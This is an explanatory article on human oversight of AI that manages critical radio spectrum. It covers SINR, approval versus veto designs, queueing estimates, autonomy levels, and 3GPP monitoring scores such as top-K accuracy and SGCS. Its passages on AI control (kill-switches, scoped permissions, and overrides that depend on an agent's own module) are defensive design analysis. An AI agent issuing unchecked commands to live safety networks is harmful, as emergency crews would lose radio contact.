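# Human oversight of AI in critical radio services, and handing control to experts when performance drops

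## Critical radio services and the AI used to manage them

A critical radio service is one whose failure can endanger life. Examples include police, fire and ambulance radio, voice channels between pilots and air traffic controllers, maritime distress channels, and satellite navigation. Regulators, network operators and researchers use artificial intelligence (AI), or propose to use it, to help keep these services usable by finding interference, choosing frequencies and adjusting transmitters. A common safeguard in these plans is to monitor the AI's performance continuously and have a human expert take over when performance drops. The protection this gives depends on how soon someone notices the drop, what the radios do until the expert is ready, and how well the expert performs.

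### Spectrum, interference and SINR

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that radio equipment uses to carry information. Two transmitters can share a frequency if they are far enough apart, but if they are too close, each sends unwanted energy into the other's receivers.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, maintains the Radio Regulations, the treaty that defines radio interference. ITU's *Radio Interference backgrounder* gives the treaty's definitions. Interference is the effect of unwanted energy on reception, which shows up as degraded performance, misread messages or lost information. It is harmful if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts any radio service operating within the rules. The threshold is lower for radionavigation and other safety services, where interference is harmful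 if it endangers their functioning.

Engineers express the state of a radio link as the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR:

SINR = S / (I + N)

S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, I is the total power of unwanted transmissions arriving there, and N is the power of background noise from the surroundings and the receiver's own electronics. These powers are tiny, so engineers write them in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which 0 dBm is one milliwatt and each decrease of 10 is a tenfold reduction in power. They express ratios between powers in decibels (dB), on the same kind of scale.

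Take a handset that receives its signal at -90 dBm, which is one picowatt (a millionth of a millionth of a watt), over noise at -100 dBm, or 0.1 picowatts. With no interference the ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10, a margin of 10 dB. Now a second transmitter on the same frequency reaches the handset at -90 dBm as well. Interference and noise add up in watts, so the ratio becomes 1 / (1 + 0.1), about 0.91, or -0.4 dB. The unwanted energy is now slightly stronger than the signal. The same sum for other strengths of interferer gives:

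| Interferer at the handset | SINR |
|---|---|
| none | 10.0 dB |
| -110 dBm | 9.6 dB |
| -100 dBm | 7.0 dB |
| -90 dBm | -0.4 dB |
| -80 dBm | -10.0 dB |

An interferer well below the noise has little effect on a radio link. Once it rises above the noise, each tenfold increase in its power lowers the link's signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio by almost 10 dB. As the interference grows, a data link slows down and an analogue voice channel becomes rough, until the message no longer gets through.

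### Who manages the spectrum

International law gives special standing to safety services, which the Radio Regulations define as any radio services used, permanently or temporarily, to safeguard human life and property. One ITU recommendation states that these services need more reliable reception than radio services generally require, as well as special measures against harmful interference. "Critical radio service" is a broader term that also covers an ordinary mobile network when fire crews depend on it.

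The Regulations also rank users. According to slides from a 2024 ITU seminar, a secondary service must not cause harmful interference to a primary service and cannot claim protection from interference the primary service causes. In a shared band, the incumbent is the user with prior rights, whom newer users must protect.

Governments negotiate the worldwide allocation of frequency bands at a conference held every four years, and national regulators license users within those allocations. techUK's *Artificial Intelligence for Spectrum Management* (2025) is a good guide to the United Kingdom. Two consultancies, the Smith Institute and Spectrivity, wrote it for the UK Spectrum Policy Forum, an industry body that advises government and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom authorises civilian use. Public bodies have access to about 52% of UK spectrum, and the relevant government department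 typically manages its own share.

Network operators decide whatever the licence leaves open, such as a base station's channel, transmit power and antenna angle. In a few shared bands, automated software coordinators also grant and withdraw permission to transmit. The main example is the US 3.5 GHz band, where these coordinators protect naval radar.

Oversight of what people transmit is patchier. techUK reports that Ofcom normally investigates after someone complains, although critical systems such as airport communications are monitored continuously. The ITU's *Next generation spectrum monitoring* (2024) describes the traditional approach, in which trained operators read spectrograms (plots of signal strength by frequency and time), identify transmitters and track down violators. The ITU concedes that these skills are "hard to replicate or scale". That scarcity is part of its case for automation,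 but it also complicates any safeguard that relies on the same people being free to step in.

### What the AI does

Detection and classification come first, because a system cannot avoid a transmission that it has not found. A neural network takes in raw radio samples, or a spectrogram treated as a picture, and outputs whether a signal is present and of what type. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SpectrumFM*, trained a large model of this sort to fill in hidden stretches of recorded signals and predict what came next, then adapted it to four spectrum tasks. The model achieved an AUC of 0.97 at telling occupied from empty spectrum when the signal was 4 dB weaker than the noise, which means it would rate a randomly chosen occupied sample above an empty one about 97 times in 100. This result comes from datasets, and Zhou and colleagues observe that earlier models often generalise poorly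 to unfamiliar environments, which a disaster area is likely to be.

The related task of flagging anomalies uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal spectrum data and rebuild it. The network rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, so a large error signals an anomaly. According to techUK, the network needs many examples of past interference events to recognise the early signs of a new one. Such examples are scarce. NITRD (2025), the US federal programme that coordinates computing research, listed reports of interference events among the spectrum datasets that participants at one of its workshops most wanted, along with data for validating models.

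Other models predict interference before it happens. They learn from past records how antenna direction, transmit power and network load together affect the total interference at a receiver. An operator can use the model to test a change before making it on the air.

Assigning channels and power, or adjusting antennas, goes further because the output is an action. Researchers often use reinforcement learning for this, in which a software agent tries settings and receives a numerical reward when the outcome is good. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks* (2021) describes a typical experiment. In simulated networks of 6 to 207 cells with 1,000 users, each agent observed the SINR of every user its cell served and changed the tilt of the cell's antenna. In the formula above, tilting an antenna changes S for the cell's own users and I for users in other cells, so an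 agent that optimizes only for its own cell can make the network worse.

### Deployed systems, trials and proposals

Diao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodied Intelligent Spectrum Management* that most spectrum management still uses fixed assignment, based on expert knowledge and rules set in advance. Their alternative, in which drones and other mobile agents sense the spectrum and choose channels and power, exists as a prototype.

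The clearest deployed case is T-Mobile's self-organising network, software that changes antenna angles, signal routes and power use across its US cell sites without waiting for an engineer. T-Mobile's *Built Tough* (2025) reports that the software made more than 121,000 antenna tilts during Hurricanes Helene and Milton and over 12,000 adjustments during the Southern California wildfires of January 2025. More than 350 members of the Los Angeles Fire Department had T-Mobile's priority service during those fires. The software made tens of thousands of changes during Winter Storm Fern a year later, according to T-Mobile's *Every Second Counts* (2026).

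So automated adjustment of a network that firefighters use is already routine. But the figures only count actions, and do not show how many of the changes helped, how many came from machine learning rather than older fixed rules, or whether an engineer reviewed any of them. John Saw, the company's technology chief, said in Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO* that bringing human engineers into the loop is "going to take a while", and that the network can now reorganise itself without much manual intervention.

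Detection tools are also sold commercially. The US company DeepSig, for example, sells a neural network that identifies and locates known and unknown signals in real time. Regulators are mostly at the trial stage. South Korea has a pilot at three monitoring sites, with sensors covering 30 MHz to 7.5 GHz and an AI that examines spectrogram images for unusual events. The ITU reports that the government plans to extend the pilot nationwide. The British government has put £5 million into "spectrum sandboxes", which are local experiments in spectrum sharing. One of them built a prototype for automating a type of licence.

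There are also many proposals. *Data-Driven Spectrum Access Technologies for 6G* (2026) offers four techniques for letting future mobile networks share bands with satellite and radar incumbents. One senses an incumbent's signal and quickly blanks out the affected parts of the mobile channel. *Federated Agentic AI for Interference-Aware Adaptive Spectrum Coordination* (2026) proposes AI agents that coordinate spectrum between separately managed networks. Specialists have not settled when these methods outperform conventional engineering. At a US government spectrum conference in August 2026, a panel on ISART's *Evaluation Frameworks for ML vs. Classical Radio Solutions* (2026) opened by asking when machine learning is justified.

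### The takeover proposal

People use the names of these safeguards loosely, so this section defines them. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must approve the AI's proposed action before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop design, the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop or overrule it. A fallback is an automatic switch from the AI to a simpler or previously tested method, such as a fixed channel plan, with nobody needing to be present. Expert takeover is the transfer of decisions from the AI, or from its fallback, to a qualified person. Fallback and expert takeover both depend on performance monitoring, which means checking a model's results or inputs while it is in service, and on a trigger, which is the rule that determines which monitoring results lead to an intervention.

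In a short passage on trust in the British report of February 2025, the Smith Institute and Spectrivity write that validating a model in real time allows immediate action if its performance drops below established benchmarks, and that "a domain expert can take over as soon as model performance drops". They say this could be particularly relevant to managing interference for emergency services. The passage does not give a benchmark or a time for the handover, or describe what controls the radios until the expert takes over. The report's summary table of recommendations to Ofcom does not include the takeover. The suggestion is mostly about systems that did not yet exist, since the same table places AI for real-time interference management in the medium term.

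techUK cites a US workshop for the surrounding list of trust measures (explainable AI, real-time validation, a human in or on the loop, thorough documentation). NITRD's member agencies held the workshop on 28 and 29 August 2019 in Rome, New York. The event programme, NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence & Wireless Spectrum* (2019), lists a working group on the validation, assurance and certification of AI-enabled sharing, and a keynote on a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA to optimise spectrum "without human intervention". The official abstract of the workshop's findings, NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Wireless Spectrum* (2020), states that AI solutions must be "able to be verified and validated". techUK gives no reference for its sentence about an expert taking over, and neither the programme nor the abstract describes a test of such a handover, so the sentence has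 less support than the footnotes first suggest.

The British report calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", although in the strict sense it is not, because the AI acts without prior approval until its performance drops. The broader definition in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) does cover it, since it includes any approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The difference between the two senses matters to firefighters. If a person must approve every change, they have a chance to catch a bad channel assignment before it reaches the radios. Under the takeover proposal, an expert is called only after the assignment has gone out, the crews' reception has suffered and the monitoring has registered the loss.

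The expert's position also differs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop around the task with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In its medical example, a radiologist performs all four, noticing a wrong output, judging it a danger to the patient, deciding to override it and correcting the report. If software does the monitoring and a trigger makes the decision, the radio expert joins only at the intervention step, without having followed the earlier ones.

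The Spectrum Policy Forum returned to the problem at a workshop in spring 2026. techUK's *UK SPF Cluster 1 event roundup* (2026) reports that the liveliest discussion was about how to prove that AI decisions stay safe and compliant when they happen within milliseconds. Participants wanted incumbents to report whether they were suffering interference, and they wanted continuous logs so that engineers could reconstruct events later. Such logs alone would not let a person take over in time.

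### An illustrative case: temporary cells at a large fire

One imagined case makes these arrangements easier to compare. A wildfire has destroyed several mobile masts in hilly country, and the operator brings in four temporary cells, three on trucks and one on a drone, to connect the crews. An AI sets each cell's frequency and transmit power and revises them as crews move. The crews' handsets send it reports of SINR and failed calls. Before switching the AI on, engineers prepared a fixed plan of channels and power levels as a fallback. A radio engineer at the incident command post can take over, but has other duties. Part of the public mobile network still works nearby and uses some of the same frequencies.

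Most parts of this example are real. *Supporting public safety during Los Angeles wildfires* (2025), from FirstNet, the US network for emergency services operated by AT&T, reported temporary cells at a beachfront command post during the fires of January 2025. *Towards Providing Connectivity When and Where It Counts* (2021) proposes moving base stations to keep up with a fast-moving forest fire. The AI part comes from simulation and design work. In *Autonomous Navigation and Configuration of Integrated Access Backhauling for UAV Base Station*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a reinforcement-learning algorithm to choose the position and antenna tilt of a drone-borne base station that replaces one destroyed in a disaster. The replacement had to serve emergency users on the ground while keeping a good link back to the rest of the network. Choosing frequency and power for several cells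 at once is the imagined part.

In such a place, the temporary and public networks can interfere with each other. *Deployable Networks for Public Safety in 5G and Beyond* (2021) simulated the two side by side in four arrangements, with the public network alone as the baseline, because a temporary cell can bring drawbacks as well as coverage. Temporary cells can also interfere with one another. Suppose a crew in a valley receives its own cell at -90 dBm over noise at -100 dBm, and a second cell on the same channel reaches the valley at -100 dBm. The crew's SINR is 7 dB. Another crew then moves behind a ridge, and the AI raises the second cell's power tenfold to reach it. The crew behind the ridge gets a usable signal, but the second cell now reaches the valley at -90 dBm and lowers the SINR there to -0.4 dB.

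## Where people sit in the decision: approval, supervision and veto

The power increase that spoiled reception in the valley could have reached the second cell in three ways. The engineer at the command post might have approved it, failed to stop it in time, or known nothing about it because they had only set limits for the AI that morning. Requiring approval is the strict human-in-the-loop design. The other two are human-on-the-loop designs, which differ in whether anyone can stop an action before it happens.

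### Three designs

Under prior approval, the AI shows the engineer a proposal and waits for a decision. It might propose raising the second cell from 1 watt to 10 watts, and show the SINR it predicts for the crew behind the ridge. The engineer can accept, reject or amend the proposal. If the engineer does nothing, the radios keep their present settings, which protects the valley but leaves the crew behind the ridge without a usable signal.

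A person can catch a bad proposal only if the right information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly, which are the conditions *Keeping an Eye on AI* sets for successful monitoring. Here the engineer needs to see the predicted SINR in the valley, because a screen without it shows only the proposal's benefit. The software should also recalculate or withdraw old proposals, because twenty minutes after the AI makes one, the crew may have left the ridge.

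The second design gives the engineer a veto window, which is the time between the AI announcing an action and carrying it out. The screen can look the same as before, with a countdown added. The engineer can stop the action during the countdown, or reverse it later. But the AI now acts unless the engineer stops it, so if the engineer is on the phone to another agency and misses the countdown, the AI raises the power.

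In the third design, people set limits in advance and the AI acts at once within them. The engineer sees logs and alarms and can tighten the limits or switch the AI off, but the AI carries on unless the engineer steps in. Much of the work therefore moves from correcting single decisions to reviewing results across many decisions and changing the system, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls systemic oversight.

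*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), a group led by network operators, describes how such limits could work. It places software checks before and after the AI's decision, the last one just before a command reaches live equipment. It also calls for kill-switches that can be activated by people or by preset thresholds. These shut an AI agent down in an orderly sequence so that the live network keeps running.

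The effect of a power limit depends on whether it applies to each change or to total power. Suppose the engineer lets the AI at most double a cell's power. Doubling the second cell's power lowers the valley's SINR from 7 dB to 5.2 dB, a much smaller loss than the tenfold increase caused. But if the limit applies to each change separately, three doublings lower the SINR to about 0.5 dB. A cap on total power prevents this, but it also stops the AI from giving the crew behind the ridge the tenfold increase they need, so the AI must find another channel or ask the engineer.

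Limits can also apply to results, such as the interference that other users receive. According to techUK, participants at the Spectrum Policy Forum's 2026 workshop discussed replacing fixed, worst-case interference limits with limits based on probability and better live data. That would free spectrum that the fixed limits leave idle. For a safety service, someone would also have to decide in advance how often a breach is acceptable.

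### How fast radio decisions come

Only the slower decisions in a radio network leave time for a person to take part. The O-RAN Alliance, which large operators founded to make radio networks more open, divides control into real-time, near-real-time and non-real-time loops. The last row of this table lists planning separately, though it is at the slow end of non-real-time work.

| Loop | Time scale | Typical decisions | What a person can do |
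|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | under 10 milliseconds | which handset transmits next | set rules beforehand |
| Near-real-time | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | handing a call from one cell to another, managing service quality | set rules beforehand, stop the software |
| Non-real-time | over 1 second | policies for the faster loops, antenna and power settings, model training | approve or veto the slower decisions |
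| Planning | hours to months | licences, sites, fixed channel plans | approve each decision |

People give instructions to the slowest controller, the non-real-time one, which passes policies to a near-real-time controller that directs the base stations. The AI in the fire case revises channels and power every several minutes, so a person could approve its proposals one by one. Each base station also chooses which handset transmits next, often a thousand times a second or more, and does so whatever the engineer does. The claim that a network has a human in the loop is therefore unclear unless it specifies which control loop.

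The number of decisions can rule out individual approval even when each one is slow enough for a person to review. Antenna tilt used to be a planning decision. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cellular Networks* (Shafin, Liu and colleagues, 2019) described engineers setting antenna beams from test drives and then leaving them unchanged, often for months or years. By contrast, T-Mobile's automated network made around 30,000 antenna changes during Winter Storm Fern, according to the company's technology chief in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. At 15 reviews an hour, one engineer would have needed 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to check them all.

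The data may also arrive too slowly. Shafin and colleagues wrote that base stations typically report performance counters every 15 minutes, with thousands of indicators in each report. An engineer with a 30-second veto window and 15-minute-old counters has very little current information for deciding whether to veto. In the fire case, the handsets' reports would have to reach the engineer's screen much sooner.

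### Approval as a queue

How long would the fire crews wait for approvals? A simple single-server queue gives a rough answer. Assume that proposals arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and that one engineer deals with them in order, at an average rate of μ an hour while working. Review times vary randomly around their mean (they follow an exponential distribution), and the engineer does nothing else. Once the queue has settled, the mean time from proposal to decision, including the review itself, is:

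mean turnaround = 1 / (μ - λ) hours

An engineer who clears 15 proposals an hour spends four minutes on each. With four temporary cells, the results are:

| Proposals per hour | One per cell every | Engineer busy | Mean turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 minutes | 40% | 6.7 minutes |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 17 minutes | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 15 or more | 16 minutes or less | always | grows without limit |

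Going from 12 to 14 proposals an hour triples the turnaround time, even though the engineer reviews each one just as quickly. At 12 an hour, only about 22% of decisions come back within five minutes. Both figures are optimistic for a real fire, because the engineer has other duties and a change in the wind can move every crew at once, causing a burst of proposals.

Adding a second engineer to the same queue cuts mean turnaround at 14 proposals an hour from 60 minutes to about 5. But proposals for neighbouring cells affect each other. Each engineer could approve a power increase that is harmless alone, and the two increases together could drown out the crew between the cells.

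### How much a veto window catches

A veto avoids the queue, because most actions go ahead without anyone touching them. The difficulty is stopping the bad ones in time. Suppose that the engineer would eventually recognise and stop every bad action, and that the time this takes follows an exponential distribution with a median of two minutes. The share of these actions stopped within the window is then:

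share caught = 1 - 2^(-window / median)

For a 30-second window this is 1 - 2^(-0.25), or about 16%, so about 84 of every 100 actions that the engineer would have stopped still go out to the radios.

The 16% estimate is too high because the exponential distribution includes some nearly instant responses. If the engineer needs at least 20 seconds to read the announcement and the median response time stays at two minutes, the share falls to about 7%. Attention also lapses during long, quiet stretches of supervision.

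With a five-minute veto window, the engineer catches 82% of bad actions, and catching 95% takes nearly nine minutes. But every good action then has to wait that long too, which is longer than the mean turnaround for prior approval at six proposals an hour. Bad actions also still go through whenever the engineer is away. A short veto window therefore suits an engineer who is already watching the screen, while for someone with other duties it is mostly a way of being informed.

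### What the levels of autonomy measure

Industry bodies grade networks by how much of this work people have handed over. TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, has six levels and scores five tasks at each: setting the goal, noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, and doing it. This table shows two of the tasks, combining *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025), which assigns each task to a person or the system, with the description of Level 4 in Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026).

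| Level | Name | Who notices | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | people | people |
| 1 | Assisted | people | people |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | both | people |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | system | both |
| 4 | High autonomy | system | system |
| 5 | Full autonomy | system | system |

At Level 4, people still help set the goal, and the rating applies only to selected scenarios. A scenario combines one job with one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio network. So an operator that announces Level 4 may have reached it in one scenario and be far below it in all the others.

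Other bodies have similar schemes. ITU Recommendation Y.3173, *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020), sets out dimensions and a method for rating 5G and later networks. 3GPP, which writes technical standards for mobile networks, has a grading scheme that *ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes as equivalent to TM Forum's.

A network's autonomy level does not show whether people approve, supervise or can veto its decisions. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* assigns each task to people, to the system or to both, but does not specify how people and the system work together on shared tasks. A network whose engineer approves every channel change could therefore have the same level as one whose engineer has 30 seconds to object. The difference is large for a fire crew, so the level is a poor substitute for a description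 of who can stop which actions, and when.

Reports also differ on which level operators have reached. NGMN wrote in August 2026 that most are at Level 2 or 3. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network compared this with an Accenture study that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. The gap is too wide for timing to explain, which suggests that ratings depend heavily on who does them. TM Forum has found its assessment tool too subjective and is revising it.

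Validated scenarios are firmer evidence. By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, according to Telecoms Tech News. One covers an AI agent that NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, has deployed to deal with radio interference. The agent manages atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades NBN Co's fixed wireless service. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, reports that the agent predicts the degradation, finds the cause and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback and "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". The fixed wireless service covers 800,000 homes and businesses.

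That is the third design in live use, on a broadband network. The announcement omits how many events fell outside the standard flow and how long engineers took to deal with them. People still matter most in those cases. Telecoms Tech News cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from handling exceptions.

### Language-model agents in network operations

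Many of the newer agents use large language models to interpret instructions, plan steps and call other software. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) reported in November that operators are deploying agents to analyse network data, find faults and recommend actions, while acting without human intervention remains the longer-term aim. An agent that only recommends actions fits the approval design, in which the engineer makes the final decision.

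NGMN expects language-model agents to work in non-real time and leave faster control to existing applications with a narrow scope. At the fire, an agent might turn an instruction such as "keep every crew connected, medics first" into a channel plan, and tested software would then adjust power within that plan. The engineer could approve the plan once instead of approving twelve settings an hour. This would shorten the approval queue, but the engineer would also have to foresee how the whole plan will behave as the crews move.

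NGMN warns that AI agents can issue hallucinated commands, which is one reason for the final check before they reach live equipment. It also recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, and having them expire when the task ends. In September, Daws (2026) reported in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that TM Forum had urged operators to restrict agents' authority and verify their actions. TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a project that uses permissions to block out-of-scope actions before they affect a live network.

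According to NGMN, many of the screens that people would need to give instructions, approve decisions and step in do not exist yet. NGMN also says that current frameworks don't adequately address how engineers receive escalations and override agents, which could make safety practices inconsistent.

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) lets people enter configuration commands directly, but sends those commands to the system's decision-making module for execution. If that module fails, the override may fail too, so an engineer at a fire needs a way to reach the radios that does not depend on the agent.

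Requiring human approval is much easier to justify in a regulator's office, where a licence can usually wait a day for someone to read the file. In *Accelerating Radio Spectrum Regulation Workflows with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Ghasemi and Guinand (2024), who work at a Canadian government research centre, proposed agents that would help to issue licences, study whether services can share a band and investigate complaints of interference. They also built an experimental chatbot there that guides people through licence applications. They want people to keep overseeing the agents because decisions about spectrum have far-reaching consequences and some cases are ambiguous, new or a matter of fairness.

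### When to wait for a person

Prior approval is most justified when an action affects many users or is hard to undo. Moving every temporary cell to a new channel could briefly disconnect all the crews, and a poor choice of channel could interfere with another emergency service. Automatic rollback restores the old settings, but it can't recover a call for help that was missed in the meantime. Shafin and colleagues add that engineers can usually work out the worst case for conventional methods and prepare for it, whereas an AI may offer no worst-case guarantee, however well it performs on average. NGMN accepts that critical changes may need a person's approval, and suggests running highly autonomous systems under supervision at first and giving them more freedom as trust in them grows.

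The argument against requiring approval is that waiting can do as much harm as a bad setting. NGMN reports that human oversight of major decisions adds delay when operators deal with faults in their core networks, and that the constraints of current automation sometimes prolong the effects on service. China Mobile says, according to Fierce Network, that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut average repair times for faults and complaints by 30%. This gives the argument some support, but the company also automated fault diagnosis, so it is unclear how much of the cut came from dropping approvals. Approval can also become a formality. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An engineer who clears a backlog by accepting everything is in that position.

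Whether approval is worth the delay depends on what the proposal would do. Suppose, using invented numbers for the fire, that one proposal in 20 would leave a crew without radio for 30 minutes, and that the engineer catches four out of five of these. Approval then prevents an average of 1.2 minutes of lost service per proposal (30 × 1/20 × 4/5), but at 12 proposals an hour it also delays each one by 20 minutes. If the proposal would reconnect a crew that has no signal, the delay adds far more time without radio than the check prevents on average. If it would only improve a link that already works, the delay does almost no harm and the check is worthwhile.

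The size of the possible mistake matters just as much. With the same error rates and 20-minute delay for a disconnected crew, requiring approval prevents as much lost radio time as it causes when a bad action would lose 500 crew-minutes of contact, for example by cutting off 20 crews for 25 minutes each. Changing the channel of every cell could plausibly cause a loss that large, but a small power increase at one cell could not.

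Operators should sort actions before an incident starts, by how much harm a mistake could do and how much a delay could do. The AI can make small, reversible changes within limits to restore a lost signal. Changes to the whole channel plan can wait for the engineer's approval, and smaller changes must wait too if the law requires approval for them.

The crew behind the ridge is still the hard case, because it urgently needs a tenfold power increase that is dangerous to someone else. A mixed design could let the AI double the power at once, in which case the valley would lose less than 2 dB, and ask the engineer to approve the rest after showing the predicted effect on both crews. Doubling the power may not be enough to reach the crew behind the ridge, which would then stay out of contact until the engineer answers.

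## Measuring whether a live model still works

Letting the AI adjust power within limits is sensible only while its predictions stay good. They can get worse even if nobody touches the software, because the model learned from past data and the crews, their traffic and the fire keep changing. A recommendation from ITU (2026) on monitoring AI in service names two forms of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when crews work in canyons but the training data came from flat ground. Concept drift is a change in the right output for the same inputs. For example, if a technician fits a different antenna to the second cell, the same power will have a different effect in the valley, even though the crews' positions and traffic haven't changed.

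Operators can draw on four kinds of evidence about a running model, and each has a blind spot.

| Evidence | Example at the fire | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Later measurements | compare the SINR predicted for the valley with what handsets then measure | whether another setting would have worked better |
| Service indicators | count corrupted data blocks and dropped calls | the cause, and crews with no signal to report on |
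| Input data | compare crews' positions and signal levels with the training data | concept drift, and whether a change matters |
| The model's own uncertainty | read the probability attached to each output | errors made with high confidence |

### Checking predictions against later measurements

The most direct check is to compare a model's predictions with what later happens. 3GPP has worked out the details of this check for two uses of AI in 5G, choosing beams and predicting the state of the radio channel. 3GPP wrote these standards for mobile networks in general, but temporary cells at a fire could use AI for both tasks.

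The ground truth comes from reference signals, which are patterns the receiver knows in advance. A phone can compare what arrives with the known pattern to work out how the signal changed on the way.

A base station with many antennas can concentrate its power into narrow beams, but it has to find the best beam for each phone. Measuring every beam takes time and airtime, so an AI model predicts the best one from measurements of a few. *On the Combination of AI and Wireless Technologies* (Sun, Cui and colleagues, 2024) summarises simulations that companies submitted to 3GPP. With measurements of about a quarter of the beams, the models picked the best one 70% to 90% of the time.

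To check such a model in service, the base station sends reference signals on the beams and the phone measures them. 3GPP's *TS 38.214 V19.1.0* (2025) specifies how the phone keeps score. On each measuring occasion it finds the strongest beam or beams, and looks up the AI prediction closest in time, which must be within 64 slots (8 to 64 milliseconds at common settings). If at least one of the strongest beams is among the K beams that the AI listed, the occasion counts as accurate. The phone reports the total, which gives:

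top-K accuracy = accurate occasions / occasions checked

This score does not reflect the size of a mistake. Suppose the best beam reaches a phone at -90 dBm. Choosing one at -90.3 dBm does no harm, while choosing one at -110 dBm loses 99% of the power, but each counts as one miss. Sun and colleagues describe a looser score that counts any beam within 1 dB of the best as correct, and the same kind of model exceeded 90% on it. *CFM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models of radio channels, also measures the gain lost in decibels, which separates serious errors from near-ties.

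Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, point out that measuring more beams gives a better check of the model but cancels more of the AI's saving in reference signals.

An interference detector has no equivalent check, because nobody knows an unknown transmitter's signal in advance. Engineers can record a false alarm when they investigate and find nothing, but they can't log a missed signal until somebody complains.

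### The similarity score SGCS

3GPP's other use of AI concerns channel state information (CSI), the phone's report of how signals from each base-station antenna reach it. The base station uses the report to choose a precoder, which sets each antenna's amplitude and phase so that the transmissions reinforce each other at the phone. According to Huang and colleagues, phones typically report every 40 to 160 milliseconds, and a moving phone's channel can change a good deal in that time. An AI can predict the channel between reports.

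3GPP scores the result with the squared generalized cosine similarity, or SGCS:

SGCS = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖²‖w‖²)

Here w is the correct precoder, which the phone computes from later reference signals, and ŵ is the AI's version. Each is a column of complex numbers, one per antenna, that encode amplitude and phase. The superscript H turns ŵ into a row and reverses the sign of each phase. The product ŵᴴw multiplies the row and the column antenna by antenna and adds the results. The single bars give the size of that sum. The double bars give the length of a column, which is the square root of the sum of its squared amplitudes. Dividing by the squared lengths removes any difference in overall power.

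The score runs from 0 to 1. For two antennas that should transmit equally and in phase, w = (1, 1). If the AI gets the second antenna's phase wrong by 60 degrees, |ŵᴴw|² is 3 and the squared lengths of w and ŵ are both 2, so the SGCS is 3/4. An error of 90 degrees gives 0.5, and one of 180 degrees gives 0 because the two signals cancel. For a phone with one antenna, the SGCS is the received power as a fraction of the best possible, so a score of 0.5 means a loss of 3 dB.

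A low score does not always mean that the model is at fault. 3GPP's *Topic summary* on AI for the air interface (2025) collects proposals and simulations that companies brought to a meeting in October 2025. The phone maker vivo trained a separate model for each of three speeds. It reported a score of 0.993 when the phone's motion changed the channel slowly (a Doppler spread of 20 Hz), 0.902 at 50 Hz and 0.298 at 100 Hz. At a carrier frequency of 3.5 GHz, these correspond to roughly 6, 15 and 31 km/h. A model trained on all three speeds scored 0.296 at 100 Hz, so swapping one of these models for another would not have helped at that speed. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that noise can lower prediction accuracy when the signal weakens, even though the model still captures how the channel behaves.

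### Running a conventional method in parallel

A low score is easier to interpret next to the score of a simpler method in the same conditions. 3GPP built this comparison into Release 19, the set of standards whose core radio work it finished in 2025. Under the text agreed in 3GPP's *Session notes for 8.1 Maintenance on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), the phone calculates two SGCS values. One compares the AI's prediction with a later measurement. The other compares the last measurement before the prediction with the same later one, to show how well the network would have done by keeping the old value. If the AI scores 0.60 and the old value scores 0.30, conditions are difficult and the AI is helping. If the old value scores 0.85 instead, the network would do better without the AI.

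The ratio of the two scores can mislead because, as Qualcomm warned at the October meeting, it can be high when both are low. For example, scores of 0.10 and 0.05 give a ratio of 2, although neither precoder is much use. The four-bit report that 3GPP adopted uses the same code for every score up to 0.30, so the network could not tell these two apart. A later proposal to 3GPP was to test how often the prediction beats the old value, and to test the AI's own score separately.

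Companies also disagreed about whether anyone can verify a phone's scores. Qualcomm and Ericsson argued that test equipment cannot determine how accurate they are, while Apple suggested simulating a known channel and recalculating the scores. Verification matters because the base station makes the decisions, and 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* lets it request either measurements or finished scores from the phone. If it requests scores, it relies on the phone's calculations. This monitoring is optional, and Ericsson noted that a phone can support AI prediction of the channel without it.

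Parallel running is straightforward for predictions because the network can score two predictions against the same outcome. But only one channel plan can be on the air at a time, so engineers have to estimate what the other would have done. At the fire, they can calculate some of this. If the fixed plan gives the second cell 1 watt instead of the AI's 10, they can work out that the valley's SINR would return to 7 dB. The estimate is less certain when the other plan would also have moved handsets to different cells.

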